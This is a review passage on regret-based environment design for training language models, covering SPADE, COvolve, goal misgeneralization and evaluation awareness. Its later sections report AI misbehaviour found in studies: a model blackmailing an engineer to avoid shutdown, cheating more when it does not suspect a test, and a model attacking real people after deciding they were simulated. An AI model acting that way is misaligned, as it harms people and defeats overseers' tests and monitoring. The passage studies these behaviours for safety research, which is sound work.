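Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, trained one language model to play two roles: a designer that writes environments and an agent that acts in them. Both roles use the same network weights but different instructions. When the environments are games, training works as follows:

1. The designer receives a document from a collection of 15,000 maths and science texts, along with earlier games that had high regret. It writes a new game as a Python program that sets a task, responds to each action and calculates the reward.
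2. An automatic check starts the game and tries a few actions. If the program fails, the designer tries again, up to five times.
3. In a separate call, the model reads the game's code and writes a hint of a few sentences. The hint may explain the key idea but not give the exact answer.
4. The agent, which never sees the code, plays the game 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it.
5. The agent learns from its attempts without the hint, and the designer learns from a reward based on the gap between the two sets of attempts. Both updates change the same weights.

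The gap serves as the estimate of regret:

estimated regret = average reward with the hint − average reward without it

Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns 0. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, the estimate is 0.7. If it succeeds 95% of the time either way, the estimate is 0, because it has already mastered the game. If it never succeeds, even with the hint, the estimate is also 0. The designer therefore gains nothing from games that are too easy or impossible.

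The agent with the hint replaces PAIRED's antagonist. This solves a problem with estimates such as MaxMC and learnability, which are zero for any level the agent never solves. If the agent always fails a game without the hint but always wins with it, the estimated regret is 1.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the hint, though. If a game requires a password that the agent cannot work out, and the hint gives most of it away, the estimated regret is high but training cannot reduce it. The ban on exact answers makes this less likely, but in one game that Liu and colleagues show, the hint revealed the required sequence of tests almost outright.

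### The reward that the designer received

In practice, regret made up only part of the designer's reward:

designer's reward = 0.4 × regret score + 0.6 × difficulty score

The regret score is the estimated regret divided by 0.15, limited to between 0 and 1. The difficulty score is 1 if the agent wins between 40% and 60% of its attempts without the hint, and it falls gradually outside that range, reaching 0 at 15% and 85%. The table applies these rules to the three cases above and three others, assuming the agent's success rate stays the same while it trains on the game.

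| Game | Success with hint | Success without | Estimated regret | Designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard but learnable | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.52 |
| Mastered | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium difficulty | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.87 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Never won without the hint | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The designer receives less reward for the game with the highest regret than for a coin toss, which has no regret. Liu and colleagues use the difficulty score to keep games within the agent's ability, and regret to choose the ones the agent can learn most from. This is a sensible way to build a curriculum, but it is closer to learnability than to minimax regret. It also gives little weight to the games that matter most for goal misgeneralization, those in which the agent consistently does the wrong thing.

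### Results on reasoning and tool use

Liu and colleagues trained three open-weight Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. They compared SPADE with two kinds of training on fixed environments. One used games the same model had written in advance, and the other used RLVE, a set of 400 hand-built environments with adjustable difficulty. The table gives the average score on eight benchmarks that the models did not train on, covering maths, science, programming and puzzles.

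| Training | 4B | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Fixed games by the same model | 39.9 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| RLVE | 42.5 | 53.8 | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 44.1 | 55.5 | 58.3 |

At 30 billion parameters, SPADE beat RLVE by 5.3 points. About four-fifths of SPADE's gain over the untrained model came from the four puzzle benchmarks, the ones most similar to the training games. Scores on two maths competitions rose by only about one point each.

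In a second setting, the designer wrote simulated tools, a database and a series of user instructions, each with a program to check whether the agent had carried it out. Compared with the untrained model, the trained 30B model scored 5.7 points higher on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a test of calling software functions, and 13.9 points higher on ACEBench-Agent, which involves longer tasks with tools. Liu and colleagues did not train a fixed-environment baseline for tool use, so it is unclear how much of these gains came from adapting the environments.

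They did test versions of the method with parts removed in the games setting. The next table gives the best average each version of the 30B model reached on the same eight benchmarks.

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Designer rewarded for "learning potential" instead | 55.9 |
| Two kinds of reasoning skill instead of six | 53.7 |
| No source documents | 53.5 |
| No memory of earlier games | 53.2 |
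| Fixed games written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Untrained model | 50.2 |
| No designer training and no memory | 40.5 |

Learning potential measures how far the agent's success on a game differs from its recent average for that skill. It can be as high for a game the agent always wins as for one it always loses, which may explain why it did worse than the full mixture of regret and difficulty. However, no version rewarded the designer for difficulty alone, so the experiments don't show what regret added.

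Results from the smaller models suggest that regret may not have been essential. For long stretches of training, the average estimated regret of the 4B and 8B models was below zero, which means the hints were making them worse. Both models still improved by more than five points over their untrained versions.

Variety seems to have mattered a great deal. Without source documents, the designer at one point wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. The designer also changed during training. The share of its physics games that stated the relevant formula at the start fell from 25% to 5%, although the instructions for writing games stayed the same.

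The last row of the table is harder to explain. When the model kept writing new games but had no designer training or memory, it scored almost ten points lower than with no training. Yet training on games the same model had written in advance raised its score slightly.

### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about an idealized game in which regret is the designer's only reward. The designer chooses how often to present each environment from a finite set, and the agent chooses from the policies that training could produce. In every pure Nash equilibrium, the agent does as well without hints as any of those policies could, on every valid environment. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

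- The designer presents only valid environments.
- With the hint, any policy earns the best return that any available policy could earn without it.
- Some available policy does as well without hints as the agent does with them, on every environment.

Under the second assumption, the estimated regret equals the true regret. Under the third, the agent could switch to a policy with no regret on the designer's current environments, so at equilibrium it must already have none there. If it had regret on any other environment, the designer would gain by presenting that one instead, so the agent has no regret on any environment.

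The second assumption is very strong. A hint that raises success from 20% to 90% violates it if some policy could reach 100% alone, and the negative estimates for the smaller models violate it too. The third assumption resembles the 2025 proof's assumption that one policy can have zero regret on every level, and it rules out games like the password example. The theorem also treats each environment's hint as fixed, so it doesn't cover a designer that learns to exaggerate the gap through its hints.

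The theorem doesn't apply to the reward the researchers used, either. Suppose the only environments are the coin toss and the game the agent never wins without the hint. The designer earns 0.6 from the coin toss and 0.4 from the other game, so it presents only coin tosses. The agent can't improve at these, and neither side gains by changing strategy, but the agent's regret on the other game is 1. Liu and colleagues discourage games like the coin toss by telling the designer that random guessing should almost never win. They acknowledge that they have not proved hint-based regret produces the best curriculum.

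### Policies and environments written by a language model

Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, used a language model in a different way. Their system doesn't train the language model, GPT-5.2. Instead, GPT-5.2 writes both the environments and the policies as ordinary Python programs. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several new versions of the current policy, and the system keeps the one that does best on the newest level.
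2. The system tests every policy so far on every level so far, with 100 episodes for each pair.
3. It calculates how often to use each policy so that the lowest average success rate on any level is as high as possible.
4. The model writes several variations of the newest level, and the system keeps the one where this mixture of policies does worst.

Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time on the first level and 30% on the second, while another succeeds 40% and 80% of the time. Using the first policy in 40% of episodes and the second in the rest gives a 60% success rate on both levels, which is better than either policy's worst result. Keeping old policies in the mixture also protects against forgetting, since a policy rewritten for the newest level may fail on earlier ones.

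Sygkounas and colleagues use maximin return, not minimax regret, so they wrote helper functions by hand to exclude impossible levels. In their driving simulator, though, other drivers can behave so erratically that perhaps no policy always succeeds, and the adversary may then choose levels where every policy does badly. They name minimax regret as a possible replacement for the helper functions.

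They tested the policies on environments that the system had not generated. In an unfamiliar town in the driving simulator, the mixture scored 0.71 out of 1, compared with 0.62 for the newest policy alone and 0.13 for choosing among all the policies with equal probability. On three maze benchmarks, the mixture and the newest policy both succeeded every time. These averages come from only two runs of the system. GPT-5.2 consistently failed when it had to write a policy for the hardest level in each setting without the easier ones first.

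COvolve's policies are code that a person can read, which would be useful for safety. A reader might notice, for example, a line that always sends the mouse to the top-left corner. But the agents that companies deploy are mostly language models themselves, and nobody can read their goals this way.

### A missing test, and a reward written by the designer

SPADE and COvolve both measure how capable an agent becomes. As of December 2026, no study seems to have tested whether regret-based training prevents goal misgeneralization in a language model, although one could be easy to miss because work on self-generated environments is growing quickly. The maze experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues remain the closest evidence.

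Language models, unlike the maze agents, have also learned a great deal before this kind of training begins. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about their intended values, then trained them on identical examples of good behaviour. The models could still end up with different values, because the examples were consistent with more than one set of values and the earlier documents influenced which set a model adopted.

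A proper test would need a task where a proxy goal fits almost all the training environments. For example, an assistant might handle refund requests where the company's policy nearly always allows the refund. It could learn to follow the policy or to give customers what they ask for. Researchers could train one group of models on a fixed mixture of requests and another on requests that a designer chooses for high regret, then compare how the two groups handle requests for refunds that the policy forbids.

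If the designer also writes the reward, low regret shows only that the agent scores well on that reward. Suppose the designer writes a request for a refund that the policy forbids, but its checking program looks only for a refund in the database. An agent that correctly refuses appears to have high regret, so it would learn from training to break the policy, just as the mouse learned from the faulty reward to prefer yellow balls.

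SPADE's checks for tool-use tasks reject goals that the agent can't reach or that are already met at the start. They don't establish that meeting a goal does what the user wanted. Because one model plays both roles, it can also repeat the same error about the policy in the task, the hint and the check. A separate model or a person could write the checks instead, which would make shared errors less likely but each new environment more expensive.

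### When training on failures fixes too little

Even with a correct reward, a model may learn to behave well only in situations like those it trained on. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at the AI company Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested a model in a fictional dilemma where it could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which it behaved well.

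This reduced misbehaviour on the tests from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice reduced it to about 3%, and using a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1%. But training on these dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The researchers warn that such training can make problems harder to detect, because the test no longer reveals them.

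Another dataset, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, worked better. It produced the same improvement on the tests as the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with less than 1/28 as much text, and the model also did better in the audits.

These results matter for adversarial training because an adversary finds specific situations in which the model fails. If training corrects the model's behaviour only in those situations, the model could pass every case the adversary has found and still have the same underlying problem. The adversary's reward also depends only on which situations it chooses. Regret doesn't measure the quality of the responses the model learns from, and that quality made a large difference in these experiments.

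A defender of regret-based training can reply that Kutasov and colleagues used a fixed set of dilemmas, so training stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of situation. Once the model behaved well in those dilemmas, an adversary that maximizes regret would move on to situations like those where the audits found failures. The reply is reasonable, but it requires a designer that can produce such situations and a reward that penalizes bad behaviour in them. SPADE's repeated rotating maze shows how easily a designer can get stuck on one kind of environment.

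The defender can also argue that variety helps. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to simple chat environments, behaviour on the dilemmas improved faster, even though the model never needed the tools. But Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, found that adding more kinds of environment without more computation could worsen the performance of agents that work with images. Training one model on a mixture of environments, rather than a separate model on each, reduced performance by 10.7% with images but by only 1.3% when text replaced them. A text-based designer may therefore have more room to add variety.

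### When the model suspects a test

A model may also recognize generated environments as artificial, and it could then learn to behave well only in them. It would have low regret on every level the adversary can build, but deployment would not be among those levels. Monitoring during real use might still catch such a model. However, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the institute's pre-deployment tests indicate that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

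A model can recognize a test without acting differently because of it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that, in 43% of audit transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

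*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 could complete a task by cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment.

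An adversary could exploit this difference. If each instance of cheating reduced the agent's reward by one, its regret would be 0.34 without the sentence and 0.07 with it. A designer that maximizes regret would get almost five times as much regret by leaving the sentence out, so it would learn to remove signs of a test, which a fixed set of tests can't do. This argument works only if the reward penalizes cheating. If the reward program can't detect cheating, a successful cheat has no regret.

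Suspecting a test can also lead a model to behave badly. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models and advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

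That advice supports penalizing harmful actions in generated environments too, so that a model can't earn reward for them by deciding that the environment isn't real. But the designer still has to write environments realistic enough to bring out the behaviour being tested. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) surveyed how researchers build environments for language models. They found well-established methods for checking that an environment works correctly, but much less research on measuring how faithfully it represents the real world. Developers could base environments on records of real use, which would make them harder to recognize as artificial, but such records would contain few rare situations and no new ones.
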